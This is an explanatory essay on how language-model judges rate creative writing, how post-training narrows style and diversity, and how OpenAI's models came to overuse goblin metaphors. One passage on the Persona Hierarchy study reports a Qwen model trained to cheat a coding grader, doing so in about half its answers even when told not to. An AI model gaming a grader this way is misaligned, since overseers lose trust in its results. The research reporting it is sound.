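A judge can disagree with readers without favouring any particular style. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed group and M-A-P, introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, each pair matched for correctness and length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair was included only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. Fourteen language models then chose the better text in each pair. On average they agreed with the annotators 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

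This result shows that the judges' choices had little to do with what trained readers liked. It does not show a preference for machine text over human text, because models wrote both texts in every pair. Agreement about half the time could come from random choices or from a consistent bias. For example, a judge that always picked the text with more similes would agree with the readers about half the time if similes were unrelated to quality in that collection.

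The difference matters once a developer trains on the verdicts. Among pairs in which one text has more similes than the other, let p be the share that the text with more similes wins. As in the earlier example with bulleted lists, a reward model whose only input is which text has more similes gives similes the weight w = ln[p / (1 − p)].

When the coin-tosser labels the pairs, p is close to 0.5 and w is close to zero. Chance moves p away from 0.5 by about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of pairs, which is five percentage points with 100 pairs and 0.14 points with 125,000. The direction of this error varies from one dataset to the next. When the simile-lover labels the pairs, more data makes the estimate of the preference more precise but does not remove the preference.

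Real judges are presumably a mixture of the two. If a fraction ε of verdicts are coin tosses and the rest favour a style with probability p, the style wins with probability

p′ = 0.5ε + (1 − ε)p

Random noise weakens a judge's bias without removing it, so even an inconsistent judge can push training steadily in one direction. For example, a judge that favours a style 84.6 per cent of the time still favours it 67.3 per cent of the time after random choices replace half its verdicts. The weight learned for that style falls from 1.70 to 0.72 but stays positive.

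Noise also increases the influence of bias, as the earlier formula with λ showed. If a judge can barely predict which of two stories readers would prefer, even a slight stylistic preference can determine many of its verdicts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* warns of a feedback loop if developers use such judges to prepare data and evaluate successive models without human supervision, although the study did not train any models.

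Models can learn to agree with readers much better than this. In *Beyond Correctness*, a 7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the annotators on 81.8 per cent of the English pairs. The model writes out its reasoning before choosing, but that alone can't explain the result, since two other reward models of the same type reached only 56.8 and 62.5 per cent. General models with extended reasoning had no advantage over those without it.

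### Fitting rubrics to expert writing

Li and colleagues set out to correct the judge with human text that already exists. They kept the judge and changed the instruction from which a model writes rubrics. Each round has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric for each missing section, following the current instruction.
2. A judge scores the published section and a machine-written one against it.
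3. The researchers subtract the machine's average score from the human average.
4. Another model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, sees this gap and the judge's short explanations of the worst cases, then rewrites the instruction to widen the gap in favour of the human text.

The first trial used eight papers for fitting and five others for testing, with four sections from each. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the rubrics and the competing sections, and also judged. On the five unseen papers, the published sections started 4.2 points behind on a ten-point scale. They moved ahead in the fourth round and led by 2.76 points at the peak in the fifth. Lower scores for the machine accounted for most of the reversal. Its average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human average rose only from 3.4 to 5.0. (The two later averages differ by 2.3 points, so they probably come from a different round than the peak.)

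Other judges using the same rubrics also favored the published sections over Muse Spark's, GPT-5.6 by 1.65 points and two Qwen models by about 2 points. However, the test covers only 20 sections, and if the researchers picked the fifth round for its result on those sections, the 2.76 figure is somewhat inflated.

The fitted instruction gives the most weight to staying within a section's purpose. Under it, omission counts as a sign of judgment, and a single misplaced detail caps a criterion's score at 5 out of 10. Some of its rules are debatable, such as the one against exact results in an abstract, since many good abstracts include them. The instruction also gives the rubric-writer the explicit aim of separating excellent human writing from competent machine writing.

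That aim carries a risk, because any criterion that distinguishes human from machine text widens the gap, whether or not it has to do with quality. Xia and colleagues met this problem when their reward model apparently learned to recognise who had written a story. To reduce the risk, Li and colleagues told Kimi to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells" and did not show it the texts. They also compared papers of different quality. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in the best-written papers, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the worst. There is no reason to expect this ordering from a judge that only detects authorship. But the quality groups appear to rest on a model's ratings, so the check shows consistency between models more than agreement with expert readers.

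The need for correction also varied by genre. In a parallel trial with passages from novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners, the human text already scored 0.16 points higher than Muse Spark's continuation under the unfitted rubrics. Fitting raised the lead to 2.77 points. A model that prefers machine text to published papers therefore may not prefer it to prize-winning fiction.

Good rubrics did not correct a weak judge's preference for machine text. With the fitted story rubrics, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B still scored the machine text 0.80 points higher than the novelists' text, while GPT-5.6 scored the novelists' text 4.52 points higher.

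### Training a model on the fitted rubrics

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, rewarding it for scoring well on the fitted rubrics, with a much larger Qwen model as judge. For papers, they fitted a second set of rubrics against the trained model and trained on those too, then fitted a third set, which they used only for evaluation.

In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's by 16 to 2 for sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 for stories. Both tests were small, the readers had invented the method, and neither test compared the trained model with human writing. Still, the results suggest that rewards fitted to human text can improve a model's prose in the judgment of human readers.

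Each set of rubrics made only a narrow correction. The researchers rescaled the scores so that human text gets 10. After the first round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the second set fell to 7.0, from 10.4 before any training. The second set had been fitted to the weaknesses of one trained Qwen model, and it scored two models with different weaknesses above human text, GPT-5.6 at 11.5 and Opus 4.8 at 11.0. A fitted rubric may therefore describe the gap between experts and a particular model at a particular time, and developers would have to refit it as models change.

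Training did not always move measured style towards human writing either. In the story experiment, human sentences averaged 17.1 words, the original model's 13.4 and the trained model's 27.1. The novelists used semicolons much more often than the original model but less often than the trained model. Across twelve such features, the trained model was slightly further from the human texts than the original, although its rubric score had risen from 2.8 to 8.2.

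A second reward, computed directly from those twelve features, brought sentences back to 19.7 words and left the rubric score unchanged. The judge's score therefore did not reflect a shift that is easy to count. Correcting how a judge ranks human and machine text does not guarantee that a model trained on it will use these features as often as human writers do, and the model may only move from one machine style to another.

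### Expert and lay readers

So far "better" has meant closer to expert writing, but not all readers share that standard. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked experts and lay readers to judge the same texts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from US creative-writing master's programmes, who wrote 150 short passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts and a description of the passage. Three experts and five of the 131 lay readers judged each pair of human and model passages blind, with the majority deciding. No expert judged their own work.

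Experts preferred the human passage for its quality in 82.7 per cent of pairs. Lay readers had at most a mild preference for the prompted models' prose. They preferred the human passage for its quality in 44.0 per cent of pairs, a result that chance could plausibly produce in 150 pairs, and judged it closer to the original author's style in 52.7 per cent.

The two groups gave different reasons. Lay readers tended to praise writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, a character's inner life and the effect of particular images. Experts also agreed with one another far more than lay readers did. Their kappa values for quality were between 0.41 and 0.67, while the lay readers' values for both questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.22.

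Whether a judge is biased towards machine prose therefore depends partly on which readers set the standard. A judge that chose the prompted models' passages 56 per cent of the time would match lay readers and contradict the experts. Developers have a commercial reason to side with lay readers, who make up most of their users. But training can exaggerate lay preferences, as in the example with lists. If machine prose wins 56 per cent of the time and the reward model can distinguish passages only by whether a machine wrote them, a developer who keeps the higher-scoring passage will keep the machine prose every time, though almost no reader would choose it every time.

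Expert taste is also an imperfect standard. The experts' agreement may partly reflect a shared education. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, the same people wrote the human passages and judged the competition. In interviews afterwards, some experts doubted their own criteria. One admitted they had been "looking primarily for just readability", the quality that lay readers had praised.

### Human books as a corrective

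In a second experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They divided each book into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to produce the author's passage from the description. They excluded the test passages from the training data.

After fine-tuning, experts preferred the machine's text for quality in 62.2 per cent of 90 pairs, and lay readers did so in 68.9 per cent. Both groups judged the machine's text closer to the author's style in about four in five pairs. The change from the first experiment is not due to fine-tuning alone, because the second covered fewer authors and only one of the three models. The fine-tuned models had also learned from whole books, while the human writers worked from 20 excerpts. Still, the reversal among experts is large, and the researchers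 suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornamental phrasing that had helped experts recognise machine text.

GPT-4o presumably learned from many books during its original training, so it probably had enough examples of good prose. More likely, post-training moved it away from such prose, and further training to imitate individual authors moved it back towards one author at a time. Training on human books could therefore plausibly correct how a model writes. It is less clear that the method would work for a general assistant, which has no single author to imitate and has to write emails as well as literary fiction.

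The result also shows why machine authorship should be distinguished from machine style. A judge that preferred the fine-tuned passages would agree with the experts and might not be choosing machine style. A useful test would give one judge both sets of pairs. A judge that follows quality as experts see it should choose the machine's text more often after fine-tuning, whereas one that follows machine style should choose it less often, provided that fine-tuning removed that style.

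Neither experiment with the books used a language model as a judge. GPT-4o learned to write passages that experts liked, but nobody tested whether it also came to prefer such passages when choosing between two texts.

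## Which stage of training changes writing and which changes judging

A model could acquire a preference for machine prose without anyone rewarding it. Post-training makes assistant prose more predictable to a model. If models favour predictable text when they act as judges, the training that changes how a model writes would also change what it chooses when it judges. The second and third links of the entrenchment claim would then be a single process. Researchers can check this because some developers release a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of training.

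### Perplexity and the taste for predictable text

Perplexity, the measure of predictability used earlier for the Reddit stories, comes from a language model's predictions. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives each token a probability before seeing it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) · Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)]

If a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The exponent in the formula, here ln 4 or about 1.39, is the average surprise per token in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. If a more expected word raises the second probability to 1/2 and the others stay the same, perplexity falls to about 2.8.

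Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so further training can make the same paragraph more predictable to a model.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges overrate their own answers because those answers are more predictable to them. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from a set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations on which users had voted. GPT-4 showed the strongest bias. It agreed with users 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other model's.

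The researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they tested their explanation on the other six models. Four of these favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than users did, and to about the same degree whether or not the pair included one of their own answers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, added later, also favoured predictable answers more than people did.

If this explanation is right, own-model preference and a preference for machine style have a common cause, since text from one assistant is often fairly predictable to another. But one of the four judges, OpenAssistant's 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, fits the explanation badly. Its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers, and it favoured predictable answers, yet it slightly underrated its own.

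Later studies suggest that predictability explains part of the bias. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that four open judges gave extra support to answers from their own model family. Controlling for the probability each judge assigned to the answers reduced the estimated effect of family by 61 per cent. The researchers present this as a descriptive result and do not claim that predictability caused the extra support. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference among the most predictable quarter of answers, though it was clear in programming tasks and very slight in medical ones.

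In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's choices between answers in different languages correlated with the perplexity gap at only about −0.3 to −0.4. At equal perplexity, the judge still leaned towards English over Chinese. Predictability also cannot explain why judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) changed their scores for identical material when told that it was their own or another model's.

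All these studies examined judges that had already been post-trained, so they do not show whether post-training creates the preference for predictable text or whether a base model already has it.

### One family's writing and judging, stage by stage

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training. For OLMo 2, they used the base, SFT, DPO and final models, the last of which had also gone through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For Zephyr, they used its base model, Mistral 7B, and the SFT and DPO models. Each of the seven checkpoints wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers dropped eleven empty stories, leaving 1,389.

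Every checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, so no judge read its own family's work. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers did not ask for a written verdict. They showed two stories labelled A and B, followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was better, and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They did this in both orders and averaged the results, then fitted

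p(x) = a + b · (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c · (difference in log length)

Here p(x) is the probability that the judge chooses story x over story y. Surprise is averaged over a story's tokens and measured under a base model given the writing prompt. A negative b means the judge tends to prefer the more predictable story. If training taught judges to favour predictable prose, b would become more negative from stage to stage.

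| Checkpoint | Surprise of its stories to the other family's base model | b when asked which story is "better" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | 1.915 nats | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| OLMo 2 SFT | 9.2% lower than base | −0.048 (−0.11 to +0.01) |
| OLMo 2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 (−0.16 to +0.03) |
| OLMo 2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 (−0.18 to +0.03) |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 nats | +0.024 (−0.01 to +0.06) |
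| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower than base | +0.023 (−0.02 to +0.08) |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 (−0.03 to +0.20) |

The writing became clearly more predictable, as measured by perplexity, which fell from about 8.2 to 4.9 for Zephyr. In both model families, the fall came during SFT, which trains a model to imitate example answers. DPO, which trains it on preferences, reversed a little of the fall.

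A second measure shows a further change at DPO. Nik Khah and Bahreini scored each story under its family's final model and subtracted its score under the family's base model. A negative result means that the story was more predictable to the final model than to the base model. For OLMo 2, the results were +0.434 for stories by the base model, −0.121 after SFT and −0.567 after DPO. The base and final models scored some of their own stories, which exaggerates the difference between the first and last stages, but neither model wrote the SFT or DPO stories. DPO thus made OLMo 2's prose still more predictable to its final model relative to its base model, but no more predictable to outside models.

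Some of that familiarity is with a general assistant style, because largely the same stories were more familiar to the other family's final model. After the researchers subtracted that shared part, about two-thirds of the change across stages remained for OLMo 2 and a little under half for Zephyr.

Judging hardly changed in the predicted direction. OLMo 2's b moved from −0.057 to −0.069. The pairs it judged differed by 0.40 nats on average, so this shift changes the probability of choosing the more predictable story by about half a percentage point. Zephyr's estimates moved the other way at DPO. Only OLMo 2's base model, which had no post-training, showed a clear preference for predictable stories, with an interval that excludes zero.

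Ten prompts are too few to rule out a small effect. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that the preference could plausibly have grown by up to 2.7 percentage points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs with unusually wide gaps. OLMo 2's base judge had a lean of only two to three points, so training could have doubled that lean undetected. Even a 5-point lean would matter to a developer who trained on the verdicts, because a style that wins 55 per cent of otherwise even comparisons gets a weight of ln(55/45), or 0.20, in the reward-model example given earlier.

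### What these judges could and could not do

Before measuring each judge's preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether it could tell an intact story from a copy with its words in random order. Each judge compared 60 such pairs and had to choose the intact story at least 80 per cent of the time.

The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge did so. Zephyr has no stage after DPO.

| Family and question | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
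|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, "more creative" | 95% | 47% | 47% | 48% |
| OLMo 2, "better" | 100% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Zephyr, "more creative" | 88% | 13% | 40% | – |
| Zephyr, "better" | 97% | 88% | 98% | – |

Only the two base models passed when asked which story was more creative. Most of the trained models defaulted to "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled story 87 per cent of the time and put 99 per cent of its probability on the two permitted letters, so the result was not just a formatting failure. The researchers think the model treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

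Every judge passed the check with the word "better". The researchers had switched to this word after a pilot, and their script produced the phrase "the more better response". They repeated the check with correct grammar on the two SFT judges, and both passed again.

The failure makes the "creative" results weak evidence against a preference for predictability. If a judge often answers by position, averaging over both orders pulls its choices towards 50 per cent and shrinks b towards zero, whatever else the judge prefers. Nik Khah and Bahreini reply that the real pairs contained no scrambled text and that the judges' choices on them varied and were reasonably consistent between orders. For one prompt, Zephyr's SFT judge sensibly chose a finished story about a silver pitcher over one that stopped at "I wish". For another, it chose a story that ended with a stray "Word count: 153".

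The "better" results are more reliable, but the check that supports them is easy to pass. When one of the stories answered a different prompt, the same judges chose the relevant story only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Their choices can show whether training shifts preferences between passages of ordinary prose towards some measurable feature, but not what a competent reader of fiction would prefer or how the much larger models that developers use as judges behave.

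Training did change these judges in other ways. Under the "better" question, Zephyr's preference for longer stories more than doubled between its base and DPO models, and so did OLMo 2's preference for shorter ones. Length is one of the countable features of machine style, so the third link may hold for length in one model family and fail in another. However, the researchers cut stories off at 220 tokens, and some of the longest ended mid-sentence, which complicates any conclusion about length.

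### Predictable to whom

Wataoka and colleagues hypothesised that a judge favours text that is predictable to that judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured surprise with base models, even when the judge was a trained model, so they did not test this hypothesis directly for trained judges. This matters because training could change which texts are familiar to a judge without changing how much it favours familiar text.

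In an invented example, a judge favours the more predictable of two texts by 5 percentage points for each nat of difference in surprise, both before and after training. Before training, a human story scores 2.0 nats and a machine story 1.8, so the judge favours the machine story by 1 point. After training, the same stories score 2.1 and 1.2 nats, and the preference grows to 4.5 points. A measure based on the base model's surprise would still put the gap at 0.2 nats. It would detect the stronger preference only if, across many pairs, the stories that training made more familiar were also the more predictable ones for the base model. In these families, those two sets of stories overlap but are not identical.

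The pairs also contained no human writing. Each pair compared stories from two different training stages, so the more predictable story usually came from the more heavily trained model. When the researchers added training stage to the equation for stories of at least 400 characters, OLMo 2's "better" slopes became −0.032 for the base judge and −0.011, +0.009 and +0.011 for the trained ones. The slight lean in the earlier table could therefore reflect a preference for some other feature of trained models' prose. The researchers claim only that they did not detect the predicted drift.

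The researchers tried to build cleaner pairs, each with two equally good stories from the same model at the same stage of training that differed only in predictability. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more frequent, raised surprise by 0.77 nats per token, but one of the resulting stories contradicted itself by describing a river that had not existed for centuries as missing from a map that showed it. Choosing the less predictable of the model's ordinary stories gave a smaller gap in surprise, and two of the four that the researchers read had similar breaks in logic. Reading blind, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs.

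No judge saw those pairs, but they affect how to interpret the earlier correlations. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, readers also rated predictable stories slightly higher, most clearly for effectiveness. A judge that favours predictable text may be avoiding incoherence, at least when a model wrote both texts.

### Where answers become alike

Other research measures how similar a model's answers are to one another, rather than how predictable a text is to a model. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave 100 open-ended requests to checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 and collected 50 answers to each request. They converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for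 identical directions. The table gives the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Similarity was already high after SFT, before the models had learned from any preference pairs. Fortier and colleagues describe the later rises as modest, which fits Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3, where DPO added nearly 0.1. The requests that produced the most uniform answers after SFT still did so after the later stages. The researchers left base models out of this comparison because they need special prompts to answer, so the table doesn't show how much of the similarity came from SFT.

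Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did include the base model. They measured the diversity of meaning among 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks, for three versions of Olmo 3 7B. The Think version, which reasons before answering, lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4 per cent at DPO. Instruct lost 38 per cent at SFT and another 23 per cent at DPO. Both ended with little more than a third of the base model's diversity.

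Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training on different data. The models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated Think's SFT examples. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and was then trained on a broader collection that included answers by several GPT models. It regained a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the range of sources affects when diversity disappears, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data because the two versions had different starting points.

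This may help explain why studies disagree about the stage responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The more the SFT data has already narrowed a model's answers, the less diversity is left for DPO to remove.

Machine style concerns wording, which can vary even when content is similar. When the Think model wrote stories, its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A GPT-4.1 mini judge still preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, perhaps rightly, since base models often ramble. Neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Fortier and colleagues tested what the checkpoints preferred as judges, so their evidence covers only writing.

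### Metaphors that were there before

Fortier and colleagues suspected that SFT reveals habits the base model already has. To test this, they trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that taught the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors were about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The trained model then wrote 100 metaphors for each topic. For four of the five, one image was clearly the most common, including a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia, although neither image appeared in the training metaphors.

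Next, they added one metaphor per topic. When it used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of the new metaphors, depending on the topic. The sixth most common image rose to no more than 12 per cent when it was added instead. Food images, such as time as a sandwich, did not become more common. The researchers conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it.

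Their follow-up qualifies the second half of that conclusion. The model learned to use the sandwich metaphor once they put five to seven copies of it into the training data, which is still less than 1 per cent of roughly a thousand examples. SFT collections for real assistants contain hundreds of thousands of model-written answers. A habit of the model that wrote them could recur thousands of times, so resistance to a single odd example offers little protection.

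The researchers then looked for the same favourites in base models, which had not been post-trained, and sampled 100 completions per topic. The models produced fairly varied metaphors when given only the beginning of a sentence. But when the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, and Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. Answers on the other topics were less uniform. For nostalgia, the most common image appeared in between 16 and 31 per cent of answers.

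Prompting therefore brings out strong habits that precede post-training, but the prompt also affects which habits appear. When the researchers gave Llama three well-worn metaphors as examples, 99 per cent of its metaphors for time used a river or a thief. With three less conventional examples, the share was 29 per cent. Post-training can also change which metaphor a model uses most. Olmo 3's base model mostly described time as a thief, whereas the sample answers from its SFT, DPO and final versions all describe a river.

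### Whether an early origin clears synthetic data

Answers are already alike after SFT, so the AI verdicts used later in DPO did not cause that similarity. Synthetic data still might have, since other models wrote much of the text on which Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 trained during SFT. Even in the small metaphor experiment, the researchers used Claude to write the added metaphors and chose the training checkpoint that scored highest with Tülu 3's reward model.

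Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces in Olmo 3's base training, so tracing the habit back to the base model does not settle the matter either. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its base model was trained on more text of this kind, but they did not examine the training data of any of the three base models. A cheerful "Sure! Happy to help." may work as a cue because the model's training data included many chatbot transcripts.

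Models could plausibly have learned to call time a river or a thief from human writing alone, since people used both metaphors long before language models existed.

One result suggests that not every kind of further training would have exposed the same uniformity. Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. These versions kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, even though they started from the same base model as the fully trained versions, with whatever machine text was in its training data. But they had not learned to be good assistants. They were much less accurate on maths problems than the fully trained versions, and a judge found their stories no better than the base model's.

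A better test would use a base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common. If it also converged on rivers and thieves when prompted as an assistant, the habit would probably come from human writing and belong to c in the formula s(next) = g·s + c. If it converged much less than recent base models do, machine text in the recent models' training data would be a likely cause of the difference. The habit would then be passing from earlier models to later ones through pretraining data, and correcting the judges used in post-training could not remove it from that data.

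## How OpenAI's models came to overuse goblin metaphors

Much of the evidence on how training changes style comes from small models that researchers can retrain and compare. OpenAI has described a case in its commercial models, where a habit of mentioning goblins grew over several releases. The main source is the company's *Where the goblins came from*, released on 29 April 2026.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These percentages don't show how rare the words had been before, and OpenAI did not find the level alarming at the time. The company thinks the habit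 may have started earlier.

A few months later, staff and users noticed many more references to creatures in GPT-5.4's responses. A second analysis found them concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. This option added a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the user's message) that told the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

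Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. According to Charter 97's *OpenAI объяснила, откуда в ChatGPT взялись «гоблины»* (2026), a Russian-language news report, goblin metaphors under Nerdy increased by 3,881.4 per cent, roughly fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

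A model told to be playful will use more playful imagery, so the prompt explains part of the habit. Because the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

### A reward for being nerdy

OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task, all written by the model during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, it tended to score answers with either word higher than those without.

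That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing rewrites that differed mainly in one feature, but OpenAI reports no such test. Training would have favoured goblins whether the reward responded to the word or to the playfulness that came with it, just as a reward model can learn to favour lists because better answers happen to contain them.

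OpenAI does not explain why its models overused goblins rather than, say, wizards. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes sometimes, so goblins presumably appeared in some of the model's early playful responses.

### Why the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt. But it found that during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with it.

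The same model writes the answers under every personality, so training that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after other prompts. A reward that scores only Nerdy answers does not prevent this.

In an invented example, goblins appear in 2 per cent of answers from the Nerdy personality and 0.02 per cent of all others, and training triples the odds of a goblin under every prompt. Both shares roughly triple, to about 5.8 and 0.06 per cent, but people who use other personalities would still rarely see a goblin.

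In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a habit spreads. They used SFT to teach small models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts. The table shows the results when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". In the rows marked "with penalty", training also penalised changes in how the model answered without a system prompt.

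| Model | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

When the researchers trained under a "playful mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. The goblin rate under that prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts.

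This result is compatible with OpenAI's, because Zhao and colleagues measured the gap in percentage points and OpenAI measured proportional growth. In the invented example, the gap between Nerdy and other answers widens from about 2 to 5.7 percentage points, even though goblins become roughly three times as common in both.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. If a training prompt evokes a persona close to the default, training would change the default too, and the habit would spread to other prompts. They tested this on 120 fine-tuned models by measuring how far each training prompt's internal representation was from the default. The greater the distance, the more the habit tended to stay confined to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

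The goblin experiments used SFT, whereas OpenAI's reward acted through reinforcement learning. But the same researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a grader that it could cheat. The model cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. Behaviour rewarded under one prompt can spread to others, although cheating on a test is very different from choosing a metaphor.

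### From rewarded answers to training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers use model-written answers as examples for SFT.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

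The first three steps can happen within a single training run. The fourth can carry the habit into a later release, because developers can reuse answers long after they have replaced the model that wrote them. If the training data includes those answers without the Nerdy prompt, the next model learns to mention goblins in ordinary answers.

Such examples might also make later habits spread more widely. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under other prompts. The sycophancy spread further than it did without the goblin training, and the gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and the others fell from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

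OpenAI has two pieces of evidence that the loop reached GPT-5.5. First, investigators searched that model's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". They also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Second, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality.

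Neither finding shows that reused answers caused the increase. OpenAI does not say how many of the examples came from earlier models. OpenAI also began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected the model directly. If OpenAI built GPT-5.5 by training an earlier release further, the habit could have carried over in that model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

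These explanations affect different terms of the formula s(next) = g·s + c, where s is now how often a model writes about goblins. Reused answers and inherited weights both contribute to g, the share that passes on, while a reward applied afresh contributes to c. Only reused answers would count as entrenchment through earlier models' text. OpenAI could have separated the explanations by training GPT-5.5 twice from the same starting point, once without the creature examples, but it reports no such experiment.

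### Remedies and later releases

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words.

GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblin metaphors immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which bans mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction, for users who want the goblin metaphors.

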